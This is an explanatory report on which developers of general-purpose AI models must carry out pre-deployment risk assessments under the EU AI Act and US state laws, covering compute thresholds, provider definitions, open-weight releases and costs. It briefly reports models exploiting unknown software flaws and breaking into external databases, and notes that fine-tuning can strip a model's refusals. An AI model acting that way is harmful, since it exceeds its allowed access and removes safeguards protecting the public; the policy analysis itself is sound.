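# Pre-deployment risk assessments for general-purpose AI models: which developers must do them and at what cost

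## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is and how a law decides who must do one

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a structured judgement that a developer makes before releasing an AI model or putting it to use. It covers what serious harm the model could cause and whether its safeguards are adequate. Several laws now require some developers to make one, and lawmakers elsewhere have drafted similar rules. The laws apply to developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, but differ on which developers and models they cover.

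Under an assessment duty, the developer judges the risks itself, and may then have to publish the result or hand it to an authority. Under a licensing scheme, by contrast, a regulator has to give permission before a product goes on sale, as with new medicines. Laws differ on what the assessment contains, from tests for dangerous abilities to review by outsiders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, proposed that the result should determine whether a developer deploys a model without restriction, with extra safeguards, or not at all.

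### General-purpose models and the people who handle them

A general-purpose model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. US laws use the term "foundation model". The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good.

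The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with chosen examples or rewards for good answers. Finally, they combine the model with other software to make a system that people can use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

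One company can do all of this, or several can share the work. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate, so few companies try. Adapting a finished model can cost almost nothing by comparison. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to make a rough imitation of ChatGPT by training LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on sample answers from an OpenAI model. A third company might use somebody else's model in its customer-service chatbot without training anything. A law therefore has to specify which company must do the assessment. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider". *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that this will generally be the model's developer, wherever the company is based.

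Deploying a model usually means making it available to others. A developer can do that through a website or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can also publish the model's parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The choice matters for safety because a developer can change or withdraw a model behind an API, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. Developers also use their own models without releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report* counts this internal use as deployment too, and notes that outsiders know little about it.

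### Why check before release

For most products, the law deals with harm after it happens. The injured person sues, a court orders the maker to pay, and the prospect of paying keeps other makers careful. Some scholars, including Gabriel Weil in 2024, have argued that AI governance should also rely mainly on tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The case for checking models in advance is that this approach could fail in several ways.

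*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a 2024 paper on the nuclear power precedent, points out that a company cannot pay more than it has, whatever liability the law imposes. A developer worth $10 billion would lose everything in either a $10 billion disaster or a $1 trillion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller. The paper still proposes that developers of the most capable models should pay for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a cap that insurers can cover.

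Another difficulty is that the threat of damages depends on developers foreseeing the harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper in favour of government approval for the most advanced models, argues that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers bear the full risk. The technical reason, according to Anderljung and colleagues, is that a model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers enlarge it, but particular abilities have appeared quite suddenly, and nobody can test for every task that a general-purpose model might do. Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. A developer with no duty to look for dangerous abilities can release a model without knowing that it has them.

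A release can also be hard to undo. Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA's weights in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. If such a model had been dangerous, the person who used it to do damage might well have been a criminal or an agent of a hostile government, and either would be hard to sue successfully.

All this supports some check before release, but it doesn't show that the check will find everything. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that a developer has to deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of what it can do. Users, for instance, found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. So an assessment finds what tests can find, while the threat of liability gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly. *Catastrophic Liability*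 (2025) similarly argues that regulation has to complement tort law, which acts after the event and cannot prevent every harm.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into external databases. Those incidents fall far short of mass casualties, but they make it harder to argue that the rules address a purely imaginary danger.

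### The coverage rule and the duty

A law that requires assessments contains a coverage rule, which determines which models or developers have duties, and the duty itself, which is what those developers must do. Toner and Fist, writing up expert workshops held in 2023, treated these as separate questions and found both hard. No definition of the most advanced models satisfied everyone, and mandatory testing looked premature while nobody agreed on which tests to run.

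The total cost to developers depends on how many models the law covers and how much each assessment costs. Suppose that one assessment costs $1 million, a round number chosen only for the arithmetic, and that a law covers every notable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers would then have spent about $30 million by 2027 and over $200 million by 2030, even if the law stayed the same. If the law covered 5,000 models, the total would be $5 billion. The legislature might then prefer a requirement that costs $10,000 per model, which would reduce the total to $50 million but make each assessment much less thorough.

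A legislature need not apply a single set of duties to a single class of models. Smith and colleagues describe how the EU put lighter duties on general-purpose models and heavier ones on a subset of them. Toner and Fist set out two other designs. A law could use a narrow definition with extra criteria that bring in more models, or a broad definition with ways for companies to exempt themselves.

### What a coverage rule should be like

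Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, collected the standards that EU and US law set for legal definitions. Two of them are that a definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that the rule's purpose does not call for, or under-inclusive, missing cases that it does. Schuett traces the objection to over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality, under which EU law may not go further than its aims require, and the objection to under-inclusion to the need for a law to achieve something.

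Schuett considers the term "artificial intelligence" both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Most definitions cover programs that play games, which need no regulation. A definition that requires a system to achieve its goal excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though such a car is a clear safety concern. Rules for general-purpose models can also cover too much or too little. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, while under-inclusion leaves risky models outside rules meant for them.

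A definition that fits well must also be one that companies and courts can apply. The first four qualities below come from Schuett's list. Anderljung and colleagues add the last because a rule may need to apply while a model is still in development.

| Quality | What it requires | A rule that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | It is clear whether a given model falls inside | "Highly intelligent models", since experts dispute what intelligence is |
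| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | A definition written in equations about network design |
| Practicable | Deciding takes little effort and uses information that people typically have | A conversation test that a court must run afresh in every case |
| Flexible | It can accommodate technical progress | A list of named products |
| Decidable before training | The developer knows in advance whether a planned model falls inside | A score that only the finished model can obtain |

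A law with a vague scope costs money even when nobody goes to court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that companies unsure of a law's scope either do more than it requires, out of caution, or do too little and pay a penalty. Vagueness also harms the public through weaker protection and more litigation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) concludes that each part of a definition should correspond to something an authority can observe or find in a document.

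These qualities conflict. The best-fitting rule would cover exactly those models that could do grave harm, but a developer usually learns whether a model could do so by assessing it. The developer would then have to do an assessment to find out whether the law required one. Anderljung and colleagues concede this weakness in their own risk-based definition and expect any workable definition to cover more models than it should. They suggest a blanket exemption for models trained with little computing power as one way to limit this.

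An intent-to-deploy rule is near the other extreme. It covers every general-purpose model that its developer means to release or let others use. Developers normally know their own plans, so the rule is fairly easy to apply once the law defines "general-purpose". However, it also covers many harmless models.

### Training compute

Much of the argument over which developers a law should cover concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This total differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second.

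For the language models in common use, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from two steps. To process a token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at roughly twice the cost, which adds four. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and for those the formula counts just the part in use.)

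Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations (6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12). The US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 140 times as many. Doubling both the parameters and the training data quadruples the number of operations.

Developers can also estimate the figure by counting chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of one NVIDIA A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Training the 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 3,800 of these chips running for a week, and in practice more, because chips do not reach full speed in a real training run.

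A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before the run begins, so it can estimate the compute in advance. Few other facts about a model's likely abilities are available so early, which explains much of the measure's appeal to lawmakers. However, the usual formula covers only pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought this hardly mattered, since later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the compute and, in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model, about 14%. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* found that improvements were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, so a figure for pre-training alone now leaves out more of what makes a model capable.

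### Where rules exist in December 2026

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that three US states have enacted laws on the most advanced models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

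South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The government is generally not imposing fines for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

The US has no binding federal statute of this kind. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* mentions a voluntary federal scheme under an executive order. There is also a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act.

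## How laws define a general-purpose model

A legal definition of a general-purpose model has to exclude a model that only plays chess and include the model behind a chatbot. It also has to settle less clear cases, such as a model that writes and sings songs. The EU's definition is in Article 3(63) of the AI Act. The US state laws, beginning with California's SB 53, use a three-part test for a "foundation model". The developer must have trained the model on a broad data set and designed it for generality of output, and the model must be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

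| Element | EU AI Act | US state laws | Measurement or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mentions large amounts of data and self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of the data), but does not require them | A broad data set | Amount is measurable, breadth needs judgement |
| Generality | The model "displays significant generality" | The developer designed it for generality of output | Judgement, though design documents are evidence of the developer's aim |
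| Tasks | Can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | Tests give a score for each task, but how many tasks and what score suffice needs judgement |
| Use in products | Can become part of a variety of other systems or applications | No equivalent | Mostly observable |
| Exception | Models in research, development or prototyping, before they reach the market | No equivalent | Company records show it |

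The EU and American definitions would usually cover the same models, but the EU's depends on what the finished model can do, while the American one depends partly on what its developer intended. Suppose a company tries to build a model that only drafts contracts, trains it on text from across the web, and finds that it also writes software and answers medical questions. The EU definition covers that model, but in California the company could argue that it never designed the model for generality.

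The American wording is broader on tasks. After pre-training, a base model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. It is adaptable to many tasks, but whether it performs them "competently" is debatable.

Anyone can check whether a model produces text, and a developer can count its training tokens. Words such as "significant", "competently" and "distinct" are much harder to apply. For example, translating from French and translating from German could count as one distinct task or two.

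In the US states this vagueness has little effect, because the duties apply only to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A dispute over whether a model is general enough would arise only for a very large specialised model, perhaps one for driving cars. In the EU, developers have duties for any general-purpose model, so many more companies need to know whether their models count as general-purpose.

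### The 10^23 criterion

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, acknowledges that Article 3(63) of the Act gives companies no specific criteria to check, and that a precise list of abilities and tasks is not feasible. It instead offers an "indicative criterion", under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or can generate images or video from a written description.

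The European Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Its publication page dates them to 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which may be a misprint.

The figure of 10^23 comes from a passage in the Act's preamble under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission preferred compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. Its estimates of the compute used to train eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

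The compute test and the billion-parameter test can give different results for the same model. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the compute threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, above the threshold.

In its guidelines, the Commission bases the requirement about outputs on the view that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of abilities, but the Commission included them because they can produce varied content.

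An earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 instead of 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that universities and non-profit groups had trained several of its original reference models purely for research, and that these models were not typical of what the Act should cover. In the draft, the Commission also considered testing models' abilities directly. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, found such tests "too immature" to classify models reliably. The final guidelines leave open the option of using such tests later.

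Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models trained with that much compute, and another 126 that might have been. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, at 7.2 × 10^23 operations, is at about seven times the threshold.

Near the line, the result can depend on a developer's assumptions. One of the Commission's reference models is an image generator that took 200,000 hours of chip time. The Commission assumes that each chip could perform 300 trillion operations per second and ran at half that speed on average:

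200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23

At 45% of full speed, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22 and the model would fall below the threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer may use any method it judges accurate to within 30%, so either estimate would be acceptable.

The criterion also leaves out some of the computation that makes a model capable. For models without systemic risk, only operations that directly update the model's own parameters count. If a developer uses a large model to write training examples for a small one, the computation used to write them does not count towards the small model's total. A small model could therefore gain fairly general abilities while staying under 10^23 operations.

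### Large models that are not general-purpose

A model that meets the criterion still falls outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a general model falls within the definition even if it doesn't meet the criterion. The guidelines give eight examples of specialised models that are not general-purpose even though each took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the amount set by the criterion.

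Two of the examples, a model for chess or video games and a model of weather or other physical systems, do not meet the criterion because they generate neither language nor images or video from text. The other six technically meet it. They include separate models for transcribing speech, reading text aloud, sharpening images and filling in damaged parts of images. A transcription model generates text, but the Commission does not consider it general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. The Commission excludes a music generator for the same reason, even though it can sing lyrics. The last example is a sound-effects model that produces speech of a sort but cannot keep it coherent through a short conversation.

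In each of these examples, the developer trained the model "specifically" for its task. The developer's purpose therefore counts as evidence in the EU too, which brings the guidelines closer to the American test than the wording of Article 3(63) suggests. But the outcome still depends on what the model can do, so a developer whose transcription model could also hold a conversation could not rely on the transcription example.

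The guidelines give no matching example of a model below 10^23 FLOP that is general enough to be covered, so a developer with an efficient small model can rely only on the Act's general wording. The test is hardest to apply to these models, and their developers are likely to have the fewest lawyers.

### Who counts as the provider

The Act's duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market roughly means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business.

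If a bank pays a contractor to build a model and then offers the model under its own name, the bank is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to another company's hosting site remains the provider. When several organisations develop a model together, their coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission would decide case by case.

Responsibility can also pass to a company that had no part in training the model. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If the second company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and must document a model it may know little about.

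### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. If each of them counted as a provider, far more companies would have a provider's duties. The Commission therefore counts a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

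Suppose a medical software company takes the 8-billion-parameter model, which used 7.2 × 10^23 operations and 15 trillion tokens, and trains all its parameters further on 1 trillion tokens of clinical text:

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22

The limit is a third of 7.2 × 10^23, or 2.4 × 10^23. The company has used only a fifth of that, so it does not become a provider. To pass the limit, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number. The model's size makes no difference because it affects both totals equally. The Commission chose a relative limit partly for this reason, to avoid discouraging companies from modifying small models.

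The company may not know how much compute the original took. If it cannot estimate the figure either, a fixed limit applies. For a model without systemic risk this is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and the same modification now makes the company a provider. (For a model with systemic risk, the fixed limit is a third of 10^25.)

A customer could easily become a provider because the developer did not disclose the model's compute. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, developers report computing resources in the documentation for authorities, while the documentation for companies that build on the model covers matters such as intended tasks, technical requirements and training data.

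A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

Few companies are likely to reach the limit at present. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at typically around 1% of a model's original compute. The Commission says that few modifications may meet the criterion now, but it expects more to do so in future.

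The one-third criterion is based on compute, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Training a model to answer requests it used to refuse might take a tiny fraction of the original compute. A company that relied on the one-third figure alone would conclude that it had no duties. But the figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk.

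### Light duties for all, risk assessment for a few

Under the EU Act, a developer does not have to do a pre-deployment risk assessment merely because its model is general-purpose. The duties for every provider are mainly about information and copyright:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of any evaluation, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do
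- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from the documentation duties if the developer publishes the parameters and does not charge for the model in any form. Their developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

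The duty to assess risks applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this class, and open-source models in the class are not exempt. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

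This assessment has to continue throughout the model's life, which the Commission regards as starting with the main pre-training run. The Commission suggests fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, followed the same division. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set concerned the lighter duties and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the office. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

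### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not delay the rules for providers of general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that these providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

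The amendment leaves the definition in Article 3(63) as it was, along with the articles that set out the two levels of duties. It does affect model providers in some smaller ways:

- **Supplying high-risk systems.** A company whose model becomes part of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with that system's provider about the information, technical access and help it will supply. The amended article now names AI models explicitly, and a breach can lead to a fine.
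- **Supervision.** The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and those built into certain regulated products.
- **Codes of practice.** Providers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission still judges whether a code is adequate and publishes its verdict, but it has lost the power to give a code general legal force.

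None of this changes which models need a risk assessment, but the agreement with high-risk system providers could still require significant work from a developer with many business customers.

### Whether these duties belong in a risk-based law

The rules for general-purpose models fit awkwardly into the rest of the Act, which regulates AI systems by how people use them. As the European Commission explains, the Act bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency about others such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves the rest unregulated. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no duties.

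The objection to regulating general-purpose models as such is that it contradicts the principle behind the rest of the Act, which ties risk to how a system is used. On this view, a general-purpose model is neither dangerous nor safe until somebody uses it for something. The same language model can plan a dinner menu or rank job applicants. The Act already has strict rules for the system that ranks applicants, so extra duties on the model seem to add cost for harmless uses without regard to risk.

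The main reply is that the company selling the ranking system often cannot fix the system's faults alone. If the underlying model gives lower marks to applicants with foreign names, the company can test for this, change its instructions to the model or filter the results. But if it uses the model through an API, it normally cannot inspect the training data or correct the parameters. Other products built on the model may have the same fault, and only the model's developer can correct it for all of them at once. The Commission's guidelines justify the documentation duties on the related ground that companies building on a model need to understand it to meet their own obligations.

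The reply is a good argument for requiring developers to share information, and most of the EU's light duties require little more than that. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, which other companies can inspect and retrain. It also doesn't show that every developer should assess catastrophic risks, since a weak model may have many faults but be unable to contribute to a catastrophe.

The duties for models with systemic risk have a different justification. A criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack will not follow rules for high-risk uses, so regulating only uses would do little about that danger. For these models, the Act still regulates by risk, but the measure of risk is what the model can do.

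California's SB 53 largely avoids the objection because it places no duties on developers for models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. But this means the law doesn't require the developer of a smaller model to give documentation to companies that build on it, even if the model has many faults that those companies cannot fix.

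## Covering every model its developer intends to deploy or let others use

A pure intent-to-deploy rule requires a risk assessment for every general-purpose model that its developer intends to deploy or to permit others to use. It has no compute threshold or minimum company size, and nobody has to measure what a model can do to decide whether the rule applies.

No EU or US law uses this rule alone to decide who must assess catastrophic risks. China has applied a similar rule since 2023, for other purposes, and the EU came close to one while negotiating the AI Act.

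A developer can apply the rule before training starts, because it usually knows by then whether it plans to sell or publish the model. The rule also exempts pure research, such as a university group training a model to study how models learn and giving it to nobody. And the rule does not go out of date as training methods improve, as a compute threshold may.

A compute threshold could also miss a small but dangerous model, such as one trained on a larger model's outputs. An intent-to-deploy rule would cover it as soon as the developer planned to release it.

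### Why the rule covers low-risk models

The harm a released model does depends on who can use it and how much it adds to what they could already do. A developer's plans are good evidence of who will get access, but not of how dangerous the model is. Suppose two developers each intend to publish a model, one that can barely hold a conversation and one that can find serious flaws in banking software. A rule based only on intent to deploy or share a model would give both developers the same duty.

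For the weaker model, the result would usually be obvious in advance. California's SB 53, reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any danger from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Almost anything a weak model could tell a would-be poisoner would fall under this exclusion.

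A supporter of the rule could answer that such an assessment need only be a one-page statement that the model performs worse than others already in wide use. That would make the burden much lighter, but the developer would still have to learn that the duty exists, decide whether the model is general-purpose, run enough tests to support the comparison and keep a record.

### Five cases

Suppose a student trains a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text as a hobby project and posts it online for anyone to try. Training took about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. Because the student intends to let others use the model, the requirement would apply unless the model is too weak to be general-purpose. To argue that it is, the student would have to interpret a legal definition before posting the model. The argument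 might succeed under the EU's "competently perform" wording but is harder to make under the American wording.

A startup might train somebody else's open-weight model further on customer-service transcripts and sell the resulting assistant to small shops. The startup intends to deploy the assistant, but the rule alone doesn't settle whether it counts as a developer. If it does, it may have to repeat the original developer's assessment despite knowing less about the model. If companies that modify models don't count as developers, one could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and release the result without any assessment. A law therefore needs a separate rule about modifications.

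In the third case, a company publishes the weights of a capable model but runs no service of its own. The words "permit others to use" cover this release, and assessing the model beforehand is especially valuable because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

A developer may also give a security firm access two months before launch to look for dangerous abilities. The rule, read literally, covers this access too, because the developer is letting others use the model. The developer would then have to finish its assessment before getting the test results that the assessment needs. To be workable, the rule must exempt outside testing.

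The last case is a large company that sells access to a frontier model through an API. The rule rightly requires an assessment, but nearly every other coverage rule would too, so the case is weak evidence for choosing this rule.

### How laws define release

SB 53 defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It excludes access given for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exception. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026), also has both but adds a reference to interstate or foreign commerce.

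These three texts use training compute to determine which models they cover, and deployment to determine when a developer must publish its report. In the California and New York coverage rules, the word "intends" refers to computing power. A company that has started training a model becomes a frontier developer if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model.

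SB 1047, the California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used broader language, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required a developer to assess a large model before using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law, or before making it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use".

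The EU's term is "placing on the market", which the European Commission interprets to include providing access through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application that contains the model. It also includes some internal uses, such as using the model to run a process that is essential to a service for customers.

| Text | What counts as release | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act | Letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software | Not deployment if developing or evaluating the model is the primary purpose |
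| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Commercial, public or foreseeably public use, and most use by the developer itself | No assessment needed first if the use is exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation |
| EU AI Act | First availability on the EU market in the course of business | Models in research, development or prototyping are outside the definition until they reach the market |

Suppose a developer gives one professor a free copy of a frontier model for a history project. This is deployment under SB 53, because one third party is enough and the professor is not evaluating the model. It would probably not have been commercial or public use under SB 1047, unless the developer could foresee that the professor would pass the copy on.

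The testing exception could also become a loophole. If a developer opens a "preview" to 100,000 volunteers and collects their complaints, it is evaluating the model but also letting 100,000 people use it. Under SB 53, an authority would have to decide which purpose is primary. SB 1047's word "exclusively" would have made it much harder for the developer to claim the exception. It would also have made ordinary outside testing riskier, because a testing firm that also used the model to draft its own report would no longer be using it only for evaluation.

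None of the three US texts includes "third party" in its definitions, so a company that shares a model with a subsidiary or business partner cannot tell from those alone whether it has deployed the model.

### Proving intent

For a large company, intent to deploy would normally be easy to prove. Few investors would pay for a leading system that nobody was going to use, and an authority could look at customer contracts, price lists, launch plans and orders for the computers needed to serve millions of users.

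Intent is harder to establish for smaller and less commercial projects. A group may train a model out of curiosity, find that it works well and only then think of publishing it. If an authority asked the group during training whether it intended to deploy the model, the group could honestly say it hadn't decided. A company that wanted to postpone its duties could give the same answer.

Lawmakers can largely avoid having to prove what a developer intended earlier by attaching the duty to the model's release. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. To prove a breach, the authority only has to show that the developer released the model without publishing the summaries.

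A pure intent-to-deploy rule can also work as a ban on releasing a general-purpose model without an assessment. The change reduces the public's protection slightly if harm can come only after release, and more if the model could do damage earlier, for example if somebody steals it during training.

A developer's intent to release a model matters more when a law imposes duties before release. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training began, to protect the model against theft, to be able to shut it down fully and to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. But it identified those developers by planned compute and cost, which are easier to check than release plans. The EU's rules depend more on release plans. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission describes this duty as applying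 to models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer with no plans to enter that market could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

SB 1047's phrase "foreseeably public" would also have covered a developer that does not want its model to spread but should know that it will. Meta's LLaMA weights, for example, leaked in 2023. A rule based only on Meta's intention would have treated the model as a limited research release. Under a foreseeability test, an authority could have argued that a leak was likely once many people had the file. That argument might have failed, but Meta would at least have had to consider the risk of a leak.

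### When plans change after training

A developer that decides late to release a research model can do the assessment then, but some faults are expensive to fix by that stage. If the model has learned dangerous material from its training data, the developer might have to retrain it. A developer that planned the assessment earlier could have removed the material before training.

A change in the form of release is a more serious problem. Suppose a company assesses a model, sells it through an API for a year and then decides to publish the weights. The company intended to let others use the model all along, so a rule that required only one assessment per model would not require a second. But the first assessment probably relied on filters and monitoring that the company controlled, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

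The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" covers significant changes to how a developer deploys a model that make a new assessment necessary, such as releasing its weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune it. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for deciding which changes qualify.

California and New York also require a new report for a substantially modified model. New York's RAISE Act leaves large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. This gives developers flexibility, but if two companies make the same change, only one of them might publish a new report.

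### Open-weight release and its exemptions

Under the wording of the American texts, a developer that publishes weights would struggle to argue that it has only put a file online and that other people deploy the model. Making a model available for "modification" and "copying" fairly describes an open-weight release. The European Commission names downloads as one way of placing a model on the market.

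SB 1047 would also have required a developer's testing procedure to address risks from later modifications by others, including the removal of safeguards. This is a demanding standard for an open-weight developer. Someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the developer would have to assess what the model can do without those refusals.

The EU exempts free and open-source models from documentation duties only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the model's parameters, architecture and information about its use. A model that anyone can download but only researchers may use would not qualify.

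The reasoning behind the exemption does not extend to risk assessments. Exempting the developer from writing documentation does limited harm because open release gives other companies much of the same information. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so somebody has to test for that, preferably before the weights are public.

SB 53's definitions make no exception for open weights, and the RAISE Act's list of exceptions does not mention them. New York does exempt its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and it also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. A professor doing academic research at one of these universities could therefore have no duties for a model that a company would have to report on.

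A pure intent-to-deploy rule would create strong pressure for an open-source exemption. Many open-weight developers are volunteers or academics who earn nothing from a release and might give up on releasing a model if they had to assess it first. But a blanket exemption would free developers from assessing the releases they cannot undo. Exempting only weak open models would avoid this, but the law would then need a test for which models are weak, and the pure rule was meant to make such a test unnecessary.

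### The EU's debate over covering every general-purpose model

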